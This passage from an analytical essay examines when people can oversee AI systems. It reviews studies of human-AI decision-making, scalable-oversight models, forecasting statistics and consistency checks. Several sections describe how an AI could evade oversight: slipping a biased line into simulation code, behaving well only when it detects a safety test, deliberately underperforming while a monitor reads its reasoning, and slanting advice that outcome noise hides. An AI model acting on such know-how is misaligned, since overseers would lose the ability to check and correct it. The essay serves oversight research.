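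Part of the difference arises because four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument. But even among those who did, the estimated effect was only about 0.07. The covert remarks were short, but longer or more frequent ones would have been easier to notice. Participants already rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one.

Trust in AI also does not automatically give it influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 prize with a charity. People rated an AI adviser as much more trustworthy and convincing than a human one, but those advised by the AI did not donate significantly more or less than those with a human adviser or no adviser. The researchers had not told either adviser to persuade, and the AI mostly went along with what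 people already wanted.

An overseer is less protected from persuasion than an ordinary user, because the job requires reading and judging what the system writes. In that respect, overseers resemble the paid listeners in the debating experiments. The effects in those experiments had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. But persuading an overseer once may be enough if the approval is hard to reverse. The quiz suggests that overseers would be better protected by learning when the system has misled them, which is possible only if they can find out the right answer.

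## Is oversight easier where AI can do little better than people?

Where AI can do little better than people, one part of oversight is easier, because people lose little accuracy by keeping the final decision. But they may still be unable to keep up with an AI system, follow its reasoning or notice what it is aiming at. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore only partly right that AI is easier to control in these cases.

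### The cost of keeping a human decision

If a person and an AI system have the same information and the person always decides, the loss of accuracy has an upper limit:

cost = human error − AI error ≤ human error − irreducible error = headroom

In the clinic without the blood test, the doctors were wrong about 28% of patients, and the lowest possible error rate was 25%. However good AI becomes, letting the doctors decide leads to at most three more mistakes per 100 patients. The clinic might gladly accept those mistakes to have someone who can refuse a strange recommendation and answer for the result. In chess, by contrast, a person paired with a computer can do little better than defer to it, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

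A person's disagreement with AI is also more useful when AI is only slightly more accurate. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and the person and AI make mistakes independently. If both are right 75% of the time, the person is right in half of their disagreements, so each one is a good reason to look again. If AI is right 95% of the time and the person is still right 75% of the time, the person is right in only 14% of them. Most objections are then false alarms, so colleagues will soon stop listening to them.

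Even a small loss of accuracy can create strong pressure to defer to AI. Three mistakes per 100 patients add up to 30,000 per million. A roulette wheel with a single zero gives the casino an edge of only 2.7%, which is enough for casinos to make a profit. A firm that makes the same kind of bet thousands of times a day may be unwilling to give up a similar edge, especially if its competitors don't.

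### People who decide with AI

The best-known evidence on combining people and AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It analysed 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The differences below are in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages.

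| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

A person made the final decision in over 95% of the human-AI combinations. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, AI with 73%, and people who saw AI's answers with 69%. When the task was identifying birds in photographs, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust AI.

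The losses fit the argument about lost accuracy, because people who kept the decision gave up accuracy where AI was ahead. The gains are less informative. No combination of people and AI can beat people who are already at the limit set by irreducible error, so the nine-point gain on bird photographs shows that people had ample room to improve there. The analysis sorted tasks by whether people or AI did better, not by how close either was to the irreducible error.

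Later evidence confirms the average loss but does not clearly confirm the gain. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on oversight, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but trailed the better of the two by 0.35 in the 171 comparisons that included AI alone. They beat people by a wide margin when AI was the stronger of the two, but not when people were. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

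Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, looked more closely at seven medical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column, calculated from the published counts, covers the cases in which clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Clinicians right when they overruled AI |
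|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |

The last column matters because of a result proved by Campagner and colleagues. If AI is more accurate than the clinician, and the clinician never changes an answer on which the two agreed, the combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when the clinician is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI. This condition was not met in any of the four studies in which AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap".

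Leaving the decision to clinicians reduced accuracy less where AI's lead over them was small. The loss was about half a point for small-bowel lesions, where AI led by three points, and almost six points for bleeding risk, where it led by ten. This is what we would expect if oversight loses less accuracy where AI has little room to improve on people, although five of the seven studies used a simulated AI and none estimated the irreducible error.

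### A second opinion near the limit

People and machines can correct each other if they make different mistakes. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) statistically combined the answers of 145 people and several image classifiers that identified objects in distorted photographs. The judgments of a person and a machine correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. A mixed pair beat two people and two machines only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar benefit from mixed groups in a study of over 40,000 diagnoses.

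Those mistakes were at least partly avoidable, since some photographs fooled nearly everyone but few of the machines, while others fooled nearly all the machines but few people. Two judges at the limit would assign the same probabilities, so neither would have such mistakes for the other to correct.

Forecasting already looks more like a field where AI can do little better than people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts from ForecastBench with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found a correlation of 0.96 between their errors. The paper's cautious rule for combining the two sets of forecasts gave a squared error of 0.154, the same as recalibrated human forecasts alone. For the results of social science experiments, where the correlation was only 0.22, combining human and AI predictions reduced the error by about 3%.

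As with the Fragile Families teams, similar errors could come from shared blind spots as well as outcome noise. The forecasts were also odd, since the human ones had an error of 0.514 before recalibration, about twice what answering 50% to every yes/no question would give.

Near the limit of possible accuracy, then, a person is more useful for spotting suspicious predictions than for improving them. A doctor who knows that a certain kind of patient has a 60% chance of being ill will notice when an AI estimates 95%. The difference is only a reason to ask questions, since the AI's estimate may be based on a blood test that the doctor hasn't seen.

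The alarm also has to be independent. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so more AI systems are a weak substitute for a person. People can also lose their independence when AI helps them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions that AI had answered correctly, but the 5.3-point change on questions it had answered incorrectly could have been chance.

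*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that people rely on AI less blindly if they must commit to an answer before seeing its advice. The clinicians in the seven studies did so, but in the study of colorectal lesions they still abandoned 36% of the correct diagnoses that AI contradicted.

### Oversight as a contest

So far AI has been a colleague that makes honest mistakes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for its skill at that particular game. If the overseer's score is O and the system's is S, then

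chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Equal players each win half of the time, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

The model then relates skill at the game to general ability, g, which has its own Elo score:

- Up to a threshold g₁, the player is too weak to play properly and stays at the lowest score, E₁.
- Between g₁ and a second threshold g₂, the score is E₁ + α(g − g₁), so each point of general ability adds α points of skill.
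- From g₂ on, the score stays at its maximum, E₂. This is task saturation, where more general ability brings no better performance.

Suppose both players follow the same line, with a slope α of 1, and the task saturates at 1400. For simplicity, let skill equal general ability below that point.

| Overseer's general ability | AI's general ability | Overseer wins, with saturation | Overseer wins, without saturation |
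|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 1400 | 36% | 36% |
| 1300 | 2000 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1000 | 2000 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 1400 | 2000 | 50% | 3% |

With saturation, an overseer at 1300 does no worse against an AI at 2000 than against one at 1400. This is the clearest version of the case for low headroom, because a large gap in general ability need not mean a large gap in the contest. Saturation stops the overseer's disadvantage from growing but does not remove it. With a 36% chance of winning each contest, the overseer would win three in a row less than 5% of the time, and a single loss could cause serious harm.

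Engels and colleagues tested the shape of the curve on a game called Counting-to-21. Players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then 6, 11, 16 and 21. They asked language models to write programs that play the game, then had the programs play one another. They measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Skill was flat among the weakest models, then rose, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models deviated from the curve.

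The game has zero irreducible error, and performance on it saturates because it is easy. It is an example of task saturation, but it is not evidence that saturation occurs in forecasting or business strategy.

Debate is closer to real oversight. In one experiment, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third, which could not see the source material, chose the winner. On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge, but more capable judges chose better. Results were similar on two other question sets, and on a fourth neither debaters nor judges improved much with greater capability.

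This is encouraging, since a stronger persuader gained nothing when an equally strong opponent could answer it. But Engels and colleagues expected the flat line for that reason, so it is weak evidence about an AI that argues unopposed. Advanced debaters might collude, and all the judges were models, not people. A flat line also doesn't mean that a weak judge is reliable. For debaters 400 points above the first overseer, the researchers estimated a success rate of 51.7% even with the best number of intermediate overseers, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin.

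### Judging the AI is a separate task

The scores in this model measure performance in the oversight game. Having little room for improvement in the AI's own work does not by itself make oversight easier, because judging that work can be a different task with much more room for improvement.

Suppose an AI system recommends a site for a dam based on a flood simulation with 5,000 lines of code. The AI may not be able to forecast floods much better than the engineers who read its report, and neither may anyone else. But if it has altered one line of the code to favour a site, the engineers could in principle find the change, so missing it is avoidable error. The AI may be far better at hiding such a change than the engineers are at finding it, even if it can barely improve on their flood forecasts.

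Persuasion can create the same kind of gap. A doctor and an AI system may be equally good at diagnosis while the AI is much better at defending a wrong diagnosis. In written conversation, AI already changes more minds than champion debaters. Low headroom helps oversight most when the overseer can ignore the AI's justification and redo the task. A doctor can repeat the diagnosis of one patient, but a board can't easily redo the work behind a ten-year company strategy.

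### Speed and volume

An argument based only on mistakes leaves out the time it takes to redo the task. Suppose a loan officer and an AI system are equally accurate, but the officer needs 15 minutes per application and the system handles 10,000 a day. The bank would need more than 300 full-time officers to review them all, so it has a strong reason to defer to the system even though the system is no more accurate than they are.

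Narayanan and Kapoor think speed matters in only a few tasks, such as controlling a nuclear reactor. For these, they say, people build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast parts and keep control of the whole. This addresses concerns about the speed of a single decision, but not about the number of decisions people would have to oversee.

They largely agree with the objection about numbers. They write that if a person must approve everything an AI does, most of the benefit of automation disappears, so the reviewer either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits and monitoring, and suggest making a system's actions reversible.

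An audit of a random sample works well against common faults. An officer who reviews 32 random applications a day sees 160 in a working week. If 1% of the system's decisions are recognisably bad, the week's sample has an 80% chance of including at least one. If one decision in 10,000 is bad, the chance is 1.6%. Guarding against a rare but disastrous action requires a safeguard that applies to every case, such as a limit on what the system can do.

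Headroom also increases when people have less time. A forecaster may come close to the limit after a week's research but be far from it after five minutes. Evidence that people can match AI on a question when they have days to work on it therefore does not apply to an overseer with 500 questions in the queue.

### Equal accuracy does not reveal aims

Noise makes oversight easier in one way. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that where outcomes are noisy, many different models usually predict about equally well, and some of them are simple enough for a person to read. In their example, seven kinds of model used credit records released by the scoring company FICO to predict who would fail to repay a loan, with accuracies between 70% and 74%. The most accurate was one that people can inspect, and a single decision tree with seven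 end points reached about 72%.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains that a complicated model easily fits random patterns in noisy data that won't recur. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class then performs about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that the effect may be weaker where there is no noise. A bank that works with noisy data may therefore be able to replace an opaque system with one that its staff can check line by line, with almost no loss of accuracy. The evidence is mainly about data in tables, so this may not be possible for a system that writes strategy papers.

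The credit models also show why a performance score reveals little about how a system works. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling an outside credit score raised one model's loss by 18% and the most accurate model's by 1%. Scrambling the figures for how much of their available credit people were using raised another model's loss by 23% but did not raise the most accurate model's.

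None of these models has aims, but the same gap exists for a system that has them. Two loan systems may both be wrong about 28% of applicants, one roughly at random and the other at the expense of a rival bank's customers. Comparing their error rates would not distinguish them. Where two answers are equally likely to be right, a system can choose the one that serves its aims without losing accuracy. Noise can also hide bad advice from people who judge it by results.

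### What an evaluator can certify

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) sets out a theory of why even thorough testing has a limit, based on which things a judge can tell apart. Every judge divides the possible inputs into groups whose members look the same to that judge, a division Mahran calls a partition. The judge must reach the same conclusion about every input in a group, because the judge cannot tell them apart.

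Suppose a doctor can tell scans 1 and 2, which look healthy, from scans 3 and 4, which look ill, but sees no difference within each pair. An AI system that cannot tell scan 2 from scan 3 has to give both the same answer, so the doctor will catch its mistake on one of them. A system that can tell all four apart can work out which pair a scan belongs to and answer just as the doctor would, without revealing that it can detect differences the doctor can't.

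Mahran's main result is that this asymmetry is general. An AI that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided that each question has an acceptable answer. If the AI confuses two inputs that the evaluator separates, it must fail on one of them when the test includes both and no answer is acceptable for both. Even an exhaustive test can therefore show only that the AI distinguishes at least as much as the evaluator, without setting an upper limit on what it distinguishes.

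Harder questions do not change this, because they test the AI without making the evaluator more discerning. A more discerning evaluator helps. Another source of information, such as a log that the AI can't write to, helps only if it separates cases that the existing sources don't distinguish, so adding a second monitor that draws the same distinctions as the first is no improvement.

The theory applies even when headroom is zero. A doctor who diagnoses as accurately as possible needs to notice only the differences that affect the diagnosis. Whether a case is a real patient or part of a safety test doesn't affect it, so the doctor could miss that difference. An AI that noticed it could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Engels and colleagues predict how an overseer's chances of success fall as the gap in ability widens. Mahran describes what an overseer cannot establish, whatever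 the size of the gap.

This result assumes that the AI carries no memory from one question to the next, and it shows only that a perfect disguise is possible, not that one is likely. To use one, the AI would have to know how its evaluator sees things and be able to compute the right answers. Current models fall short of a perfect disguise. In a study that Mahran cites, models deliberately did badly on a task while another model monitored their reasoning. The monitor missed 16% to 36% of their successful attempts to underperform when they knew about it, and 2% to 6% when they did not.

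Researchers can also alter the model instead of questioning it. In another study that Mahran discusses, researchers added random noise to the weights of models that had been told to underperform. The models then performed better in all 17 combinations of model and test, apparently because the noise disrupted the pretence before it damaged their ability.

### Large headroom with easy checking

Oversight doesn't require low headroom either. Mathematics has no outcome noise, and AI's recent proofs show that the headroom is large. But a small program can check whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones. The mathematician doesn't need to be able to find the proof, trust the system that found it or know that system's goal.

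This works because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying prime numbers in order takes 23 attempts, but confirming the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Computer scientists call a problem NP if a short piece of evidence makes a "yes" answer quick to check. Mahran cites a theoretical result about debate, that a judge with only enough time to check NP problems directly could settle a much larger class of problems by hearing two ideal debaters argue.

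| Task | Can AI be far more accurate than people? | Can people check one answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker |
| Single chess move | Yes | Rarely without a computer |
| Tic-tac-toe move | No | Yes |
| Election forecast | Unknown | Not from one result |

People can thus oversee a much stronger system if its answers come with evidence they can check, but they may be unable to oversee even an equal without such evidence. Software is an important intermediate case. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that programmers already use formal verification to prove that AI-written code meets a written specification. Such a proof holds regardless of how capable the code's author is.

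A proof covers only what the specification says. A program proven to sort a list of customers could also send a copy to a stranger if the specification doesn't forbid it. The proof checker can't detect that a theorem differs from the one its user had in mind. People still have to specify what they want, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to become a larger part of human work because, as anyone who has outsourced software knows, it takes much of the effort.

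## Does noise hide bad advice?

Noise hides bad advice from anyone who judges advice by its results. This is the main objection to the view that AI is easier to oversee in noisy domains. Irreducible error limits how much more accurate a stronger AI can be, but it also makes the AI's mistakes, and any deliberate slant, look like bad luck.

Suppose an AI adviser tells a board that a merger has an 80% chance of success when the true chance is 50%, and the merger fails. The board learns little about the quality of the advice, because one in five mergers with a true 80% chance would also fail. Failure is only 2.5 times as likely when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 80%. The merger would also succeed half of the time, and the bad advice would then look good.

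### How many outcomes it takes

A standard formula gives the number of questions needed to show that one forecaster is better than another:

n ≈ 7.84 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The difference is the average gap between the two forecasters' scores, and the standard deviation measures how much that gap varies from question to question. With n independent questions, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², because luck alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time, and a real difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold to pass it 80% of the time.

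On questions where both outcomes are equally likely, a forecaster who says 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who says 55% scores 0.2025 if the event happens and 0.3025 if it does not, which averages 0.2525. The second forecaster is therefore worse by an average of 0.0025 per question, but on any one question is either 0.0475 ahead or 0.0525 behind. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.05, which is 20 times the average, so the formula gives 7.84 × 20² = 3,136 questions. An overseer who scored one such forecast every working day would need more than 12 years.

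On these questions, an error of size e causes an average loss of e², with a standard deviation of e, so the number of questions needed is 7.84 / e².

| Error in the forecast | Brier points lost per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.0001 | 78,400 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,136 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 784 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 196 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 87 |

If the AI answers hundreds of similar questions, people can detect gross errors fairly quickly from the results. But when a board or a government makes a decision only once, the result is almost no evidence of whether the AI's advice was good.

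Checking calibration takes fewer questions than comparing scores if the adviser always errs in the same direction. About 780 questions are enough to show that events the adviser gives a 55% chance happen only 50% of the time. But suppose the adviser gives every building project a 55% chance of finishing on time, when the true chance is 50% for one contractor and 60% for its rival. The forecasts are calibrated overall, even though they favour the first contractor. An overseer who didn't think to check each contractor separately would again need about 3,100 questions to show that a fully informed forecaster scores better.

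### The same questions and related questions

A comparison is much more sensitive if both forecasters answer the same questions. Suppose every event has a true probability of 80%, and one forecaster says 80% while the other says 85%. On the same questions, both score well when the event happens and badly when it does not, so most of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. About 2,000 questions are then enough to detect the difference of 0.0025 between their expected scores. If they answer different questions, the luck does not cancel out, and each forecaster needs about 171,000.

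Real questions also vary in difficulty. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), Kevin Murphy tested 12 configurations of AI forecasters on 400 ForecastBench questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between configurations for 2.7%. Comparing forecasters on the same questions removes the effect of difficulty but leaves much of the noise in outcomes. On 200 market questions, Murphy's system scored 2.3 points higher than the market price on the ForecastBench index, but the difference could have been due to chance.

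Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same statistics to tests of language models. In one example, two models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing their scores question by question reduces the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference from about 1,450 to 969. Asking each model every question ten times instead of once also helps, reducing the smallest detectable difference on 198 questions from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons the variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Asking an AI repeatedly helps less with forecasts, because an event such as an election happens only once.

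Unlike pairing, using related questions increases the number needed, because each one adds less information than an independent question would. If questions come in groups of m, and the score gaps within a group have a correlation of r, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Suppose an overseer asks 20 questions about each election, and the correlation is 0.3 because one national swing decides many of them. The factor is 6.7, so the overseer needs about 21,000 questions instead of 3,136, which would take more than 1,000 elections.

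Miller gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The true margin of error was three times the one calculated by ignoring this grouping, so the test was worth only about 1,000 independent questions. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. An evaluator whose standard errors are half of what they should be needs four times as many questions as the formula gives.

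### Small edges add up

An error too small to see in the results can still do great harm if it recurs. Suppose a gambler makes 10,000 even-money bets of one unit and has a 51% chance of winning each. After 100 bets, the expected gain is only 2 units, which is small next to the standard deviation of 10. After all 10,000, the expected gain is 200 units with a standard deviation of 100, so the gambler has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. The chance is this high because the expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

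The person on the other side of these bets loses an average of 0.02 units per bet, with a standard deviation of about 1. By the formula, it takes 19,600 bets to have an 80% chance of showing that the odds are unfair, and by then the expected total loss is 392 units. If the gambler won 55% of the time instead, about 780 bets would be enough, and the loss would be about 78 units, a fifth as much. If a bank looks only at results, an AI system that slightly misjudges thousands of its loans could therefore do more damage before the bank notices than one that makes glaring mistakes.

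### Machines that win a game of chance

Poker shows that machines can far surpass humans even when chance plays a large part. Researchers usually tested AI on heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with hidden cards and no cap on bets. Players measure winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand.

In 2015, four poker professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and won by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider this a huge margin, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues note in *AIVAT* (2016) that it was on the edge of statistical significance. The professionals might have been about as good as Claudico and merely lucky.

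The organisers of the next match, in January 2017, planned for this problem. Four professionals played a new program, Libratus, for 20 days and 120,000 hands. *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) describes how the organisers also reduced luck by pairing the professionals. Each member of a pair received the cards that Libratus held against the other, so good cards helped the humans in one room and Libratus in the other. This is the same idea as scoring two forecasters on the same questions.

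Libratus beat the professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives its final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002 if the hands are treated as independent. The hands were not quite independent, because the professionals studied the program together and the program fixed its weaknesses overnight, but the result was clear.

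That p-value implies that the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds, nearly a hundred times Libratus's average gain per hand. The results of one evening's play would therefore have been mostly luck. By the formula, it takes about 70,000 hands to detect even this large an advantage reliably, and it would take 280,000 to detect one half as large.

Better statistics can remove more of the luck. Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, estimates how much each deal helped or hurt a player and subtracts the estimate from the result. If a deal is worth five chips more than the average deal, the player's score for that hand falls by five chips. The method makes the same correction for random choices by any player whose strategy is known. These corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't favour either player. In tests, they reduced the standard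 deviation by about 68%, so about a tenth as many hands give the same precision.

Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus, a later program that played against five professionals at once, lost chips overall in its main experiment. AIVAT nevertheless showed that it was better than they were. But researchers must choose AIVAT's estimates before they see the data, because Kim and Sandholm could adjust them afterwards to produce seemingly overwhelming evidence from the same hands either that a player had won or that the player had lost.

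Overseers can measure skill more easily in poker than in most advice. People can play a hundred thousand hands in a few weeks, and everyone knows the exact probability of each card, which lets analysts subtract the luck from the results. Nobody can do this for an election or a merger, because nobody knows the true probabilities. An edge as large as Libratus's could go undetected for much longer in business or politics. Poker doesn't show that such an edge is possible there, since part of Libratus's edge came from opponents' mistakes, which a forecaster can't exploit.

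### Consistency checks

One way to avoid outcome noise is to compare the AI's answers with one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for systems whose answers people cannot judge directly. If an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it answers 40%, people can tell before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

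They tried the method on three tasks:

- **Chess.** Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person, and rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 0.6% of 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board changed its rating by more than 0.25, although this makes no difference to the game.
- **Forecasting.** OpenAI's GPT-4 gave clearly inconsistent probabilities for an event and its opposite in 11% of cases. When the questions involved conditional probabilities, 59% of its answers were clearly inconsistent.
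- **Bail.** GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse.

A beginner could recognise the chess program's errors, even though no person could beat it. But the errors were rare, and a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured such contradictions by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose an AI gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the presidency. A bettor could sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying a dollar if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so the profit is at least 20 cents whoever wins.

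Researchers applied ten consistency checks to a range of models. One tested whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models then available, failed that check more than half the time. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

More consistent models were also more accurate, but only on some checks. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions based on news articles. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's contradictions on a given check, its forecasts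 became more consistent on that check but not reliably more accurate.

Later results on models' consistency are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already reliably handled events that exclude or contain one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, put each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user, and found substantial contradictions. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock rising by more than a certain amount the next day, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most consistent model to 20% for the least. Adding irrelevant details to a question could increase this profit tenfold.

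Their comparison shows how many differences between models outcome noise normally hides. The models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy. On the same stocks and dates, 101 pairs differed clearly in consistency. The accuracy and consistency rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

Consistency is therefore a sensitive test, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. An adviser who gives an even-odds event a 55% chance is also consistent if the adviser gives its opposite 45%. Someone who always answers 50% passes several of the ten checks. Consistency checks can catch careless errors, but they will miss a slant that runs through all of an AI's answers.

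The check may also lose its value once developers train models to pass it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that training on the outcomes of forecasts makes models more consistent as a side effect, which is harmless because the training rewards accuracy. Training directly on consistency could produce a model whose answers are consistent but wrong. Still, there may be no better numerical test for forecasts of distant events. Paleka and colleagues have written 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and overseers can use them now.

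### Reasons and sources

An overseer can also read the AI's reasons, check whether its sources support its claims and ask what is missing. Murphy's system makes this easier because at each step of its research it records a probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. If the AI falsely claims that a rival company is bankrupt, the overseer can see the error at once, whatever happens to the merger.

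Software can do part of this work. Murphy tested the system on past events, where any page written after the forecast date could reveal the answer. A second AI model checked the search results the system had kept and flagged leaks of this kind in 1.5% of them.

A review of this kind catches invented facts and misread documents, but it cannot determine how much weight each fact deserves. Two honest analysts could read the same ten articles and conclude 50% and 55%, so an adviser could bias an estimate by five points without lying. An AI can also leave out an article that the reviewer doesn't know exists. Its written reasons may not be what produced the answer, and reading them may sway the reviewer.

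### Scores on many other questions

Overseers don't have to wait for the outcome of the advice itself if they can score the same AI on many questions that resolve sooner. The score should be "proper", meaning that it rewards honest probabilities, as the Brier score does. The distance between forecast and outcome is not a proper score because it rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 60% chance, an honest forecaster will be off by 0.48 on average, while one who claims to be certain it will happen will be off by only 0.40.

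A good record on short questions shows that an AI can forecast well, but not that it does so when the stakes are high. An average score weights every question equally, so a few slanted answers barely change it. Suppose an AI is accurate on 99% of even-odds questions and off by 30 points on the 1% that matter to it. Those errors add only 0.0009 to its average Brier score, and an overseer would need about 9,500 questions to detect them. An overseer who knew which questions mattered to the AI would need only 87 of those.

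## How can one tell whether a domain leaves little room above people?

It is much easier to show that a domain leaves room above people than to show that it does not. One judge who does better with the same information proves that there was room, but a failure to find such a judge may only mean that nobody has tried the right method. A researcher who suspects that people are near the limit could proceed as follows:

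1. Fix the task, the information, the time allowed for each case and the measure of error.
2. Score people and a crude rule on the same cases.
3. Estimate the irreducible error, and work out how much of the distance from the crude rule to that limit people have covered.
4. Try to beat those people with teams, more effort, new inputs and different models.

### The share of the gap that people close

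The third step has a ready-made measure. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define the completeness of a predictor as

completeness = (baseline error − predictor's error) / (baseline error − irreducible error)

A predictor that is no better than the crude baseline scores 0%, and one at the limit scores 100%. The measure was designed for economic theories, but it works equally well for human judges. It is useful because accuracy means little on its own. An accuracy of 55% would be excellent for predicting from a share's past returns whether it will rise, but terrible for predicting the Earth's movement from the positions of the sun and planets.

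One of the theories they tested was cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people value gambles. Its mean squared error seems high at 67.38, but it was 95% complete, so better theories could add little without new inputs. The best model of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete, which means their behavior had regularities that nobody had yet described. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several other settings where economic models are nearly complete, including average cooperation rates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

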